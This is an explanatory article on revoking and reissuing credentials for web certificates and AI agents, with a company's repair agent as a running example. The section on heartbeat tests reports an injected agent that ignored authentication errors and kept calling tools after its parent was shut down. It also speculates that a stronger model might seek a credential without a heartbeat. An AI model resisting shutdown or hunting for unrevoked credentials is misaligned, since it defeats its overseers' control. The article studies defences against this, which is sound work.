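When a key is stolen at a random moment, its certificate has, on average, half its lifetime left. Moving from 90-day to 45-day certificates therefore cuts the average time left from 45 days to about 22, and 160-hour certificates cut it to 80 hours. Huston doubts that the move to 45 days matters much, since an attacker needs only minutes, which is a fair objection where the attacker is fast. But shorter lifetimes also shrink revocation lists, because authorities can drop expired certificates from them.

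A six-day certificate limits an unnoticed key theft to six days only if Marlow creates a new key at each renewal. Langley's scheme lets a site renew its certificate while keeping the same private key. Once Marlow discovers the theft, it changes the key and the old certificate expires. Until then, its server keeps obtaining new certificates for the stolen key and sending them to every visitor, including the thief, who can then keep impersonating the site.

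Frequent renewal also makes a site more dependent on its certificate authority. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for two and a half hours, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. For a 160-hour certificate that leaves 53 hours to spare, so a halt of this length does no harm. On the same schedule, Dot's one-hour tokens would leave only 20 minutes. If Marlow's own issuer stopped for two and a half hours, every copy of Dot would be offline for at least an hour and a half.

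### Revoking many certificates at once

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include its private key. Few operators could tell whether anyone had taken their keys, so many replaced them and revoked their certificates as a precaution. Revocation lists grew, and browsers and other programs kept downloading them. Schanck cites an estimate by Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic, that the downloads added $400,000 to one certificate authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

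A compressed list copes better, but how much better depends on how Mozilla groups the certificates. Schanck modelled an authority that has 180 million live certificates and has revoked one in a thousand. Its share of the CRLite file is about 0.29 MB. If the authority then revokes all 14 million certificates it issued in one week, its share rises to 10.6 MB, more than the entire file for the whole web in 2024. Also grouping the certificates by expiry time would keep the share to 0.27 MB, because a group in which every certificate is revoked takes almost no space to describe. In the worst case, where half the certificates in a group are revoked, the share would be 2.24 MB. Mozilla is working on better grouping for such events.

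A mass revocation involves replacing certificates as well as spreading news of the revocation, and each affected site needs its replacement before browsers refuse the old certificate. Let's Encrypt supports ACME Renewal Information, a system through which a site's software regularly checks with the authority when to renew. Ristić (2026) notes in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that an authority can use it to bring renewals forward. After a bug like Heartbleed, the software would also have to create new keys. Staff who renew certificates by hand would probably learn of the revocation from their customers.

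### When an algorithm fails

Revocation normally assumes that one key has leaked and that a new key of the same kind is safe. If someone finds a fast way to work out an algorithm's private keys from its public ones, every key that uses that algorithm is unsafe, and Marlow's replacement key is as weak as the old one. Revocation lists don't help either, because an attacker who can forge the authority's signature can make a certificate whose serial number is on no list. Verifiers therefore have to stop accepting the algorithm.

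This became a pressing concern on 2 December 2026, when NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Neither government named the algorithms.

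NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods that it doesn't approve for those networks, including some that websites and software publishers use widely. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't describe any of these methods as broken. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

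Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family that includes the common P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger algorithms and the new list would look the same even if NSA had discovered nothing. This objection weakens Valsorda's inference considerably. But Google seems unwilling to wait for an answer, since Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Mattke (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else*.

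Whoever is right, it makes sense to start with the authorities' keys, because an attacker who breaks one can impersonate any site. Breaking the key of Marlow's website only lets them impersonate Marlow.

NIST (2026) remains confident in its existing post-quantum standards and tells organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms. Web certificates will take longer. Ristić describes Google's plan to have post-quantum certificates in production by the end of 2027. In the meantime, a site may need up to four certificates to satisfy old and new browsers.

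Marlow can install a post-quantum certificate tomorrow, but an attacker can still forge one of the old kind, and any browser that accepts both kinds will accept the forgery. The danger ends only when browsers refuse the old algorithm. Dot's tokens carry the same risk if Marlow signs them with a weak algorithm, but Marlow controls the order system and can choose when it stops accepting that algorithm. Hurst and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) both advise organisations to make sure they can change algorithms again later. For Marlow, that means building the order system so that an algorithm can be replaced by changing settings, without new software.

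### What the web has and agents lack

Web revocation became workable partly because a few companies could require certificate authorities to support it. The makers of the main browsers and operating systems each run a root programme that sets which authorities their software trusts and on what terms. An early version of CRLite worked poorly because some authorities, including Let's Encrypt, published revocations only through OCSP. Mozilla then required every authority in its programme to disclose its revocation lists, which allowed CRLite to cover them all.

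The second condition, public logs, makes CRLite's error-free test possible and also helps the owner of a stolen key. A thief who has broken into Marlow's web server may be able to get more certificates for the site from another authority, using a key that Marlow has never seen. Browsers expect certificates to appear in the logs, so Marlow can search there for any it didn't request and ask the issuer to revoke them. Marlow made the same check against its own issuer's records after its enrolment key was stolen, but the logs cover every public authority.

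Automatic renewal is the third condition and the only one that many agents already meet. Agents that use SPIFFE's short-lived credentials renew them much more often than websites renew 90-day certificates, but many other agents share a permanent key.

Agents have no equivalent of the root programmes, because they have no common issuer and no small group of companies that controls most of the verifiers. There is also no public record of agent credentials across companies. Marlow's issuer keeps its own log, but a partner can't search it for forged Dots unless Marlow provides access.

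This matters less within one company. Ristić suggests that OCSP could still work well in private settings where one party controls both ends, even with a hard fail. Marlow controls both ends, so its order system can query its issuer before every refund and refuse the refund if no answer comes. The query reveals nothing to outsiders, and an outage delays some refunds without shutting down anyone else's website.

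Revocation becomes harder to enforce when Dot deals with another company. Suppose Dot orders spare parts from a supplier, which checks Dot's certificate against a list that it downloads from Marlow once a week. After a theft, the supplier might ship parts to the thief for up to seven days, however quickly Marlow revokes the certificate. No browser maker will impose a shorter limit, so the two companies have to agree in advance how often the supplier downloads the list and whether it refuses orders when it can't.

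## Revoking an agent's keys, tokens and sub-agents

An agent that deals with several services usually holds several credentials, and revoking one leaves the others working. Suppose Marlow recalls a washing machine with a faulty door seal and has one copy of Dot arrange the repairs. That copy starts ten other agents, called sub-agents, which run on the same computer and act on authority it passes down to them. At 13:55 an intruder copies every credential on the computer, and Marlow finds out at 14:00.

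Dot's API key for the courier that delivers the new seals has no expiry date. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer it works for. Dot also has an OAuth token for Marlow's order system, valid from 13:30 to 14:30, and a SPIFFE workload certificate, valid from 13:40 to 14:40. Each sub-agent has its own token for the order system, valid from 13:50 to 14:50.

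Marlow would not cancel any of these credentials by switching Dot off at 14:00. The sub-agents are separate programs and would keep running, and the intruder has copies of everything.

| Credential | Who can revoke it | When it stops working if revoked at 14:00 | When it stops working if nobody revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier API key | The courier | As soon as the courier cancels it | Never |
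| Dot's token | Marlow's issuer | Between 14:00 and 14:30, depending on how the order system checks it | 14:30 |
| Workload certificate | Marlow's issuer | Between 14:00 and 14:40, depending on whether verifiers check for revocation | 14:40 |
| Sub-agents' tokens | Marlow's issuer | Between 14:00 and 14:50, if the issuer revokes them as well as Dot's | 14:50 |

### API keys

Marlow has to log in to its account with the courier, cancel the API key and create a new one. Any other program at Marlow that uses the same key stops working too. Surapani and colleagues say such keys are revoked manually and irregularly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed API keys an antipattern for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and work for anyone who has them. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task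 Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

Marlow may have to use an API key anyway if the courier accepts nothing else, but Dot doesn't have to hold it. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a server that stores such keys and uses them on the agent's behalf. Dot would send its delivery request to this server with a token that lasts 15 minutes. The server would add the API key, pass the request to the courier and return only the reply. An intruder on Dot's machine would never see the key, and Marlow could cut Dot off at the server without involving the courier. But one server would then hold all of Marlow's keys, so a break-in there would be much worse than one on Dot's machine.

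### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Some OAuth tokens contain a signed statement of who the agent is, what it may do and when the token expires. The order system can check the signature without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but it then doesn't learn that Marlow has revoked the token. The stolen copy keeps working until it expires at 14:30.

Other tokens are random strings that the order system can't interpret, so it has to query the issuer to find out whether a token is active and what it permits. In OAuth, this is called introspection. If the order system checks before every refund, the stolen token fails at the first request after Marlow revokes it. If it saves each result for five minutes to reduce the number of queries, the intruder may be able to use the token until 14:05.

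A status list is a compromise between these two methods. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a list in which the issuer gives each token a position when it creates the token. Each position holds one bit to mark the token as valid or revoked, or more bits if the issuer also needs to mark tokens as suspended. The issuer signs and publishes the list in compressed form, and the order system downloads it and looks up the token's position. At one bit each, a million tokens take up 125 kB before compression. As with a certificate revocation list, the issuer can't tell which token the order system is checking, but a status list is much smaller.

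A downloaded list can go out of date between downloads. If the order system fetches it every ten minutes, Dot's token could work until about 14:10 instead of 14:30. The same list would do little for a token that lasts only 15 minutes.

An intruder with a refresh token can regain access even after all of this. Suppose some customers let Dot add the engineer's visit to their online calendars. The calendar company gives Dot an access token that lasts an hour and a refresh token, which Dot can exchange for new access tokens for months without asking the customer again. If the calendar company cancels only the access token, an intruder with the refresh token can request another. Marlow has to get the refresh tokens revoked as well, and the affected customers then have to give Dot permission again. Some servers replace the refresh token every time an agent uses it. If both Dot and the intruder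 try to use the same one, the server can recognise the second attempt as a sign of theft and cancel the whole series.

Sweeney proposes keeping refresh tokens in the same store as API keys, out of the agent's reach, and contrasts this with a competing proposal that gives agents their own refresh tokens so they can work while the user is offline. Sweeney's approach is safer if someone breaks into the agent's machine, because the intruder finds no credentials there that last longer than an hour.

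### Workload certificates

According to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a SPIFFE certificate typically lasts an hour, and operators revoke it by letting it expire. Marlow therefore has to stop the SPIFFE software from renewing the certificate. All three hundred Dots may match the same registered description, so Marlow should exclude the compromised machine and leave the description in place for the others. Kasselman and colleagues point out that each renewal also comes with a new private key. This avoids a problem with websites, which sometimes renew a certificate for a key that someone has already stolen.

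If Marlow does only this, the intruder can use the certificate until 14:40. Kasselman and colleagues want agents to prove their identity with a workload certificate when they request OAuth tokens. An intruder with Dot's certificate could therefore request a new token at 14:39 and use it until 15:39, long after every token and certificate in the table has expired. Before revoking Dot's token, Marlow should tell the token issuer to refuse Dot's certificate, for the same reason as with an enrolment key.

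Marlow can also revoke the certificate explicitly. The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends revocation lists or OCSP for agents' certificates and sets a target of cutting off a compromised agent within minutes. On the web, both methods often take days to work because browsers rely on old lists and OCSP responses. Marlow can meet the target inside its own network if its servers fetch a new list every few minutes and refuse connections when they can't get one.

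### Sub-agents and cascading revocation

Dot got its sub-agents' tokens through token exchange, an OAuth standard in which an agent presents its own token and receives another for a different purpose. Sweeney notes that the standard leaves revocation to whoever builds the system. If Marlow's issuer revokes Dot's token at 14:00, the ten sub-agents' tokens may therefore stay valid until 14:50, twenty minutes after Dot's own would have expired.

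Limiting the sub-agents' expiry times would remove those twenty minutes. The IETF's *ACAP* (2026), a draft format for agents' credentials, does not allow a credential passed to a child agent to expire later than the parent agent's. Under this rule, the sub-agents' tokens would expire at 14:30.

Cascading revocation is faster. The issuer records which token each new token came from. When Marlow revokes Dot's token, the issuer uses these records to revoke every token derived from it, including those of any agents the sub-agents have started. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of cascading revocation among the causes of delegation abuse, in which authority passes through so many agents that it escapes control.

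When a user revokes a token, Sweeney requires the server to cancel it within one second and all the tokens below it within five. The server must also report how many tokens it cancelled. If Marlow expects eleven and the server reports forty, either the sub-agents have been starting agents of their own or the intruder has. Sweeney recommends allowing at most five levels of delegation, since the number of agents can grow very quickly. If every agent started ten others, the five levels below Dot would contain 111,110 agents in total.

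The one-second and five-second limits are requirements in a proposal by one person, Sweeney, who gives no measurements. They are plausible because, in this design, every request passes through the server that holds the revocation records. A server that checks signed tokens without consulting those records wouldn't detect the cascade, just as it wouldn't detect that Marlow had revoked a single token.

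Marlow can also reduce the number of tokens an intruder could steal. Surapani and colleagues recommend revoking an agent's credentials when its task ends, or when someone removes one of its tools or changes its model or prompt. If Marlow revokes a sub-agent's credentials when it books its last repair at 13:54, an intruder who copies them a minute later can't use them.

### Heartbeats from the parent agent

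Suppose Marlow's warehouse loses its connection to the token issuer. The sub-agents can still reach the warehouse's server and reserve door seals, but the server can't check their tokens with the issuer or download a status list. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes a scheme for this situation. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds, and its sub-agents must present a recent one with each request. When Marlow shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents soon lose access, without anyone having to send the warehouse a revocation.

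The scheme starts with a chain of keys. Dot has a private identity key. From it, Dot derives a separate key pair for signing heartbeats and a derivation key for creating its sub-agents' keys. The private key of sub-agent *c* comes from Dot's derivation key and the sub-agent's identifier:

private key of *c* = HDDerive(Dot's derivation key, identifier of *c*)

HDDerive always produces the same key from the same inputs, but a sub-agent can't work backwards from its own key to Dot's. Dot also gives each sub-agent a credential that ties it to Dot's heartbeats. The credential contains this hash, in which ∥ means joining two pieces of data:

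binding = H(Dot's public heartbeat key ∥ identifier of *c*)

To create heartbeats, Dot divides time into numbered periods of length Δh. The period number at time *t* is *t*/Δh rounded down. In each period, Dot hashes its public heartbeat key together with the period number, signs the result and sends it to the sub-agents. The whole message is 168 bytes.

When a sub-agent asks the warehouse for a door seal, the server replies with a random number that it has never used before. The sub-agent signs this number, the heartbeat's period number and Dot's signature with its own key. It sends the result with its credential, and the server makes four checks:

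1. The heartbeat is no older than the maximum age, W_max.
2. Dot's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The binding in the credential matches Dot's public heartbeat key and the sub-agent's identifier.
4. The sub-agent's signature is valid and covers the random number, so the request isn't a recording of an earlier one.

The server needs only a clock and Dot's public heartbeat key, which it must have stored before it lost its connection. The number of signatures it has to check grows with each level of sub-agents.

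An implementation needs two further checks. The server must verify the issuer's signature on the credential, because anyone can compute the binding from public information. Deochake includes this step when the scheme runs on top of OAuth. The server must also reject heartbeats dated in the future, because an intruder with a heartbeat dated next year could otherwise use it until then. Deochake's software did this in the tests, but the published algorithm omits the check.

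### How long sub-agents can continue

Suppose Marlow shuts Dot down at time *t*. Dot's last heartbeat has the number of the current period, *e* = ⌊*t*/Δh⌋. The server accepts this heartbeat until more than W_max/Δh further periods have begun, so its clock must read less than

(*e* + W_max/Δh + 1) × Δh = *e*Δh + W_max + Δh

Period *e* began at or before the shutdown, which means that *e*Δh is at most *t*. The server therefore stops accepting the heartbeat by the time its clock reads *t* + W_max + Δh. If the clock is slow by up to ε, the true time may be ε later. The sub-agents can continue for at most

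W_max + Δh + ε

Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and uses a maximum age of 30 seconds. Suppose the clocks agree and Marlow shuts Dot down at 14:00:00, just after Dot signs the heartbeat for that period. The warehouse accepts the heartbeat during this period and the next three, so the sub-agents lose access at 14:00:40. If Marlow shuts Dot down at 14:00:09, they still lose access at 14:00:40, 31 seconds later. Sub-agents with the latest heartbeat can therefore continue for 30 to 40 seconds after the shutdown. If the warehouse's clock is one second slow, the limit rises to 41 seconds, and if it is 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70.

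### Tests against one-hour tokens

With these settings, the longest delay Deochake measured was 39.2 seconds. The 40-second limit improves on a one-hour OAuth token by a factor of 90, but this comparison assumes nobody can revoke the token before it expires. The factor falls to 22.5 for Sweeney's 15-minute tokens and to 7.5 for the five-minute certificates Deochake also considers. A server that checks every request with the issuer does better than the heartbeat scheme as long as it can reach the issuer.

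Deochake also tested real agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one test, five worker agents reviewed code and queried databases until Deochake shut down the agent in charge of them. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls over the next 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that, which was within the 20 seconds that the test's settings allowed.

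Both groups made about four calls a second, so the whole benefit came from stopping sooner. Even a short delay gives a fast agent time to do damage. If each of those 48 calls had been an £80 refund, Marlow would have lost £3,840.

A larger test had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake shut down the top agent, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, again inside the 20-second limit. In one smaller test, an agent on the third level kept access for 8.16 seconds, exceeding the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass without explaining the extra 0.16 seconds, which may just be a delay in the measurement.

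The scheme also worked when an agent tried to resist it. Deochake gave a worker a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep calling its tools. When the only protection was a filter on the model's inputs and outputs, the worker made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, the worker still followed the instruction, but it couldn't produce a new heartbeat, so the server refused all ten calls it attempted after its last one had expired.

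Checking heartbeats added only 0.71% to the time the agents took to finish five typical tasks. But all the tests ran in a sandbox, and Deochake measured performance on a single desktop computer with simulated network delays. Nobody has tested the scheme across data centres in several regions. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models. A stronger model couldn't forge a heartbeat either, but it might look for a credential that works without a heartbeat, such as the courier's API key.

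Heartbeats help only after someone shuts the parent down. In the earlier exposure-window example, they would cut the time the revocation took to reach every verifier from two hours to 40 seconds, but this would shorten the window only from 54 hours to about 52.

### When the heartbeat key leaks

An intruder who copies Dot's private heartbeat key can keep signing heartbeats after Marlow shuts Dot down, so the sub-agents' credentials continue to work indefinitely. To stop this, Marlow has to tell every server to reject Dot's heartbeat key, but a warehouse without a connection won't receive the message. Deochake acknowledges this exception and recommends keeping the heartbeat key in a secure enclave, protected hardware that signs data without releasing the key.

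The identity key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can derive the heartbeat key. In Marlow's case, the intruder copied every credential on Dot's machine, so heartbeats would have helped only if both keys had been in an enclave. Even then, an intruder who controlled the machine could use the enclave to sign heartbeats for later periods and save them for use after the shutdown. To prevent this, the enclave would need its own reliable clock.

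Cutting off a single sub-agent is also harder than Deochake suggests. Deochake proposes withholding heartbeats from that sub-agent while the others continue to receive them. But Dot sends the same heartbeat to all ten, so an intruder with one sub-agent's key can intercept a heartbeat meant for another and use it, and the server will accept it. Dot could solve this by signing a separate heartbeat for each sub-agent, though that would require more signatures. Otherwise, Marlow has to shut down Dot and all ten sub-agents to be sure of stopping one.

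### When the network drops

The sub-agents also lose access if Dot is working properly but its heartbeats don't arrive. After about 40 seconds without one, the warehouse refuses all ten sub-agents, because it can't distinguish a broken connection from a shutdown. Deochake calls such a freeze unacceptable for critical work but still prefers this hard fail as the default, since a rogue agent can cause irreversible harm. That default is sensible for refunds, which customers can wait for, but would be a poor choice for an agent that controls a factory's cooling system.

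Losing an occasional heartbeat matters very little. In Deochake's simulation of 100 sub-agents, servers wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests when 10% of heartbeats went missing at random. But real network failures are often not random. A broken cable blocks every heartbeat until someone repairs it, so all the sub-agents stop together.

Deochake offers three ways to reduce wrongful refusals and maintains that none of them weakens safety:

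- **Heartbeats made in advance.** Dot can give its sub-agents heartbeats for the next few periods. Three extra ones reduced wrongful refusals in the simulation from 0.15% to 0.01%. But the sub-agents can still use them after Marlow shuts Dot down, which raises the limit from 40 seconds to 70. Marlow could cancel them by changing the heartbeat key, but it would need a working network to do so.
- **A grace period.** The server can accept heartbeats that are older than the normal maximum. Each additional period adds another 10 seconds to the limit.
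- **A second route.** Dot can send each heartbeat over two independent connections. This also reduced wrongful refusals to 0.01%.

Only the second route leaves the 40-second limit unchanged, so Marlow should try it first. Sub-agents can also pass heartbeats to one another, but each needs enough contacts. In a simulation, about 11% of agents never received any heartbeats when every agent forwarded them to three others, but all agents received them when each forwarded to five.

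### What the IETF drafts require

Kasselman and colleagues require every agent credential to have an expiry time and recommend a short lifetime, but set no maximum. They regard short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. For faster action, they turn to shared signals, a set of OpenID Foundation standards that let one service notify others that it has ended a session, disabled an account or seen signs of a stolen token.

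Shared signals could help with Marlow's parts supplier, which downloads a list of revoked certificates only once a week. If the supplier subscribed to Marlow's notices, it could refuse the thief's orders within seconds. It would still need the list, because a notice can get lost.

Under the draft, subscribing is optional, but a service that receives a notice must act on it "without undue delay" and must stop using any saved tokens or decisions that the notice makes invalid. The draft doesn't define undue delay, so Marlow and its supplier should set a limit in minutes in their contract. The draft also requires a tamper-evident log of authorisation decisions and revocations, with their causes. An auditor can compare the time of a revocation with the last request the supplier accepted to see how long the thief still had access after the revocation.

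Looker and colleagues' status list is nearly finished and was with the IETF's editors for publication in November 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues in September and replaced it with its own version, so the requirements may still change. No working group backs Sweeney's proposal, the only one of the three with cascading revocation and a deadline in seconds.

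### Moltbook, early 2026

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the website's public code contained a key to the database. This is normal for the software Moltbook used, but nobody had set the rules that limit what a holder of that key can see. The database contained API keys for 1.5 million agents, and anyone who copied one could post and send messages as that agent.

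Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed the table containing the keys 83 minutes later and finished securing the database within three hours, but this didn't cancel any key that someone had already copied. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, but at least one other researcher had independently found the same flaw, so other people may have found it too.

To end the exposure, Moltbook had to cancel the keys and issue new ones. Wiz describes the database repairs in detail but doesn't mention whether Moltbook replaced the keys or whether owners could replace their own. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, so replacing keys by hand at one minute per key would have taken the average owner about an hour and a half. Moltbook could have cancelled every key at once, but each agent would then have been locked out until it received a new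 one.

Moltbook also couldn't revoke the leaked OpenAI API keys that some agents had sent each other in private messages, because only OpenAI or the keys' owners could cancel them. Kasselman and colleagues' draft forbids giving the language model itself any access to an agent's credentials. That rule would help here because a model can't paste a key into a message if it has never seen the key.

The leaked records also included each agent's claim token, which a person uses to register as the agent's owner. Someone who had copied the database could present this token just as the real owner could, so Moltbook couldn't use it to decide who should receive a new key.

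## Reissuing an identity to its rightful holder

The owner of a stolen key usually proves their identity with that key, so the thief can offer the same proof. Moltbook's claim tokens had this weakness. Suppose Dot signs its orders to the parts supplier with a private key, and the supplier accepts a new key for Dot whenever the old one signs the request. A thief with the old key can register their own new key, and the supplier will then accept the thief's orders and reject Marlow's. WebOfTrust's glossary entry *pre rotation* warns that a thief can take full control of an identity this way.

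The supplier should therefore ask for something the thief lacks, such as confirmation from people who know Marlow, a signature from a recovery key that Marlow keeps away from Dot, or a new key that matches a commitment Marlow published before the theft.

### Confirmation by people

To re-enrol an agent, an issuer checks with the owner and then registers the agent again. In the system Zou and colleagues propose, an operator registers an agent by submitting its name, its capabilities and proof that the operator has logged in. If Marlow re-enrols Dot this way, the thief can't use Dot's stolen key to interfere, but could use a stolen administrator login. Marlow could guard against that by requiring two employees to approve the request, or by asking the issuer to phone a number it has on file.

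Re-enrolment is slow when many agents need it. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026), a review of network security methods, says re-enrolment is often disruptive after a master key is stolen, because every key that depends on the master needs replacing. An employee who spent five minutes on each of Marlow's three hundred Dots would need 25 hours. With a new enrolment key, the work could take minutes, but somebody would still have to confirm that the key is Marlow's.

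The owner can also choose in advance who will approve a replacement key. *Design Patterns for Blockchain-based Self-Sovereign Identity* (2020) describes a list of delegates who vote on the new key after a theft, so the owner can keep the same identity. The owner has to set up the list before the theft, and each vote requires a blockchain transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends similar guardians, with control of the account kept separate from the software that runs the agent. If Dot could approve its own new key, an intruder who controlled Dot could do the same.

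### A separate recovery key

A recovery key is used only to authorise a replacement. Dot never needs it, so Marlow can keep it in a safe, where an intruder on Dot's machine can't reach it. In *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a design for a network of agents, the owner suspends the stolen key but keeps its public half on record so that others can still check what the agent signed in the past. An owner without a recovery key has to register the agent again or ask the network's governing body to intervene.

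Marlow has to generate the recovery key independently of Dot's other secrets. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent for which this is difficult, a tiny neural network on a blockchain. Software computes all 416 of its weights from its private key, so anyone who steals the key can rebuild the network and work out any later key the owner derives from the same secret. Suzuki concludes that the owner should abandon the identity unless they have fresh randomness and a method the thief lacks for authorising the change. Even a successful replacement creates a different agent, because the new key produces new weights.

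### Committing to the next key in advance

A recovery key stays valuable for as long as the identity exists. Pre-rotation replaces it with a series of keys that each authorise one change. Smith (2019), in *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design*, made it the basis of KERI, a system in which each identity has a log of signed entries that anyone can check. Trust over IP's *KERI specification* (2026) gives the current rules. For Dot, they work like this:

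1. Marlow makes two key pairs. It publishes the first public key, A₀, and a hash of the second, H(A₁). Dot receives the private key for A₀, and Marlow locks away the whole second pair.
2. A thief copies Dot's private key. The thief can sign orders as Dot but can't appoint a new key, because the supplier only accepts one whose hash is H(A₁).
3. Marlow makes a third key pair. It then publishes a log entry containing A₁ itself and the hash of the third public key, H(A₂), and signs the entry with the private key for A₁.
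4. The supplier computes the hash of A₁, compares it with the one from step 1 and checks the signature. If both are correct, it stops accepting A₀ and accepts A₁ instead.

A₁ is now Dot's everyday key, and only the holder of the third pair can replace it.

Publishing a hash instead of the next public key also protects against a broken algorithm. An attacker who can derive private keys from public ones can't derive the next private key until Marlow reveals A₁. They could then try to forge a competing entry, but each verifier keeps the first valid version it sees, so the forgery would have to arrive before Marlow's entry. The attacker has only the time that entry takes to cross the network.

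*NostrAgent* (2026) applies pre-rotation to AI agents and adds a grace period, one hour by default, during which verifiers still accept the old key while news of the change spreads. This is convenient for a routine replacement, but after a theft it lets the thief use the old key for another hour. Marlow would then want a much shorter period, even if verifiers rejected a few of Dot's genuine messages as a result.

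### If the thief has both keys

In KERI, a key change doesn't need a signature from the outgoing key. A thief with the private key for A₁ can therefore take over Dot's identity even without Dot's current key. If the thief has both, the outcome depends on who publishes the key change first.

If Marlow does, the thief can sign orders with A₁, now Dot's everyday key, but can't replace it, because Marlow made the third pair after the theft. Marlow should immediately switch again, to A₂, which leaves the thief with no working key.

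If the thief publishes first, they reveal A₁ and commit to a next key of their own. Marlow doesn't have that key, so it can't make the next change and has to contact the supplier some other way to ask it to abandon the identity. If both publish at about the same time, some verifiers may follow Marlow and others the thief. The two conflicting entries show that someone has stolen a key, but verifiers can't tell from the signatures which entry is the thief's.

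Marlow should therefore keep the next key off Dot's machine and out of its backups. It can also divide the power to replace Dot's key among several people. An example in the KERI specification has five next keys, three with a weight of ½ and two with a weight of ¼, and the weights of the keys that sign a change must add up to at least 1. Marlow could give the ½ keys to three senior engineers and the ¼ keys to its lawyer and an escrow company. Any two engineers could replace Dot's key. If two engineers were unreachable, the third could do it with the lawyer and the escrow company. A thief with only one engineer's key could not replace Dot's key, and neither could the lawyer and the escrow company on their own.

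### ACE-GF: a new passphrase for the same secret

Some schemes replace the credential that unlocks an identity without replacing the secret behind it. ACE-GF is designed for AI agents and other software that runs unattended. Its author listed the aims in November 2025 and later added a full construction, which Wang (2026), in *ACE-GF*, presents in a version dated 24 November 2026. It starts from a random 256-bit number, the root, and stores it only in encrypted form:

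sealing key = Argon2id(passphrase, salt)

sealed file = the salt, and the root encrypted with the sealing key

key for purpose *c* = HKDF(root, *c*)

Argon2id is a deliberately slow function, so guessing a passphrase takes a lot of computation. The salt is a random value that makes an attacker repeat each guess for every file. HKDF turns the root into a separate key for each purpose, and nobody can calculate one of these keys from another. When Dot needs a key, its software decrypts the root in memory, computes the key and erases the root.

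To change the passphrase, Marlow decrypts the root with the old one and encrypts the same root with the new one. Dot's keys all stay the same, so its partners notice nothing. This helps when an employee who knew the passphrase but never had the sealed file leaves the company, but not when a thief has copied both. Wang states that anyone who has held the root, or an old sealed file and its passphrase, can still derive every key. The only remedy is a new root, which Wang treats as a new identity, so the owner has to move everything to it.

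The damage is smaller if only one derived key leaks. Marlow can derive an unrelated key from the same root by giving HKDF a new purpose label, but verifiers still have to reject the old key.

A thief who has only the sealed file can keep guessing the old passphrase, because changing it later doesn't affect the stolen copy. If the passphrase was one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely possibilities, a billion guesses would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a trillion would have about a 91% chance. A strong passphrase therefore has to be in place before the theft.

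### What the new identity should keep

In the design by Zou and colleagues, a replacement credential keeps all the attributes of the old one. This is sensible for a routine change of keys, but after a theft, the thief may have added or changed some of those attributes. Marlow could divide the attributes as follows.

| Part of the identity | What to carry over | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The same name, with a new key | Whether any verifier still accepts the old key |
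| Owner | The same owner | Whether the thief changed the contact details or the recovery arrangements |
| Permissions | Only those the owner approves again | Anything granted since the theft |
| Reputation | The record up to the theft | Ratings and complaints that the thief may have caused |
| Audit history | All of it, including the thief's actions | Entries the thief could have added or altered |

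A thief can sign an order today and backdate it to last month, and the signature will match Dot's old public key. KERI lets Marlow guard against this by adding the hash of each genuine order to Dot's log, where its position shows that it existed before later entries. The supplier can then trust the orders that Marlow logged before the theft. Marlow still has to estimate when the theft happened, because the thief could add entries of their own until Marlow replaced the key.

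### A clean slate or a full record

If a new identity starts with no history, an agent with a bad record has a reason to ask for one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that an agent can cheat one partner and appear to the next as somebody else. Suppose a repair company's booking agent has two hundred complaints about missed visits. Whether or not the agent's key was stolen, the company could report it stolen and get the agent a new identity with no complaints on record.

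Reid and colleagues want each agent's identity to lead back to a verified person or organisation. A company could then have as many new keys as it needed, and its partners would still find earlier complaints. This would also make it harder to fake a good reputation by creating many agents that praise each other.
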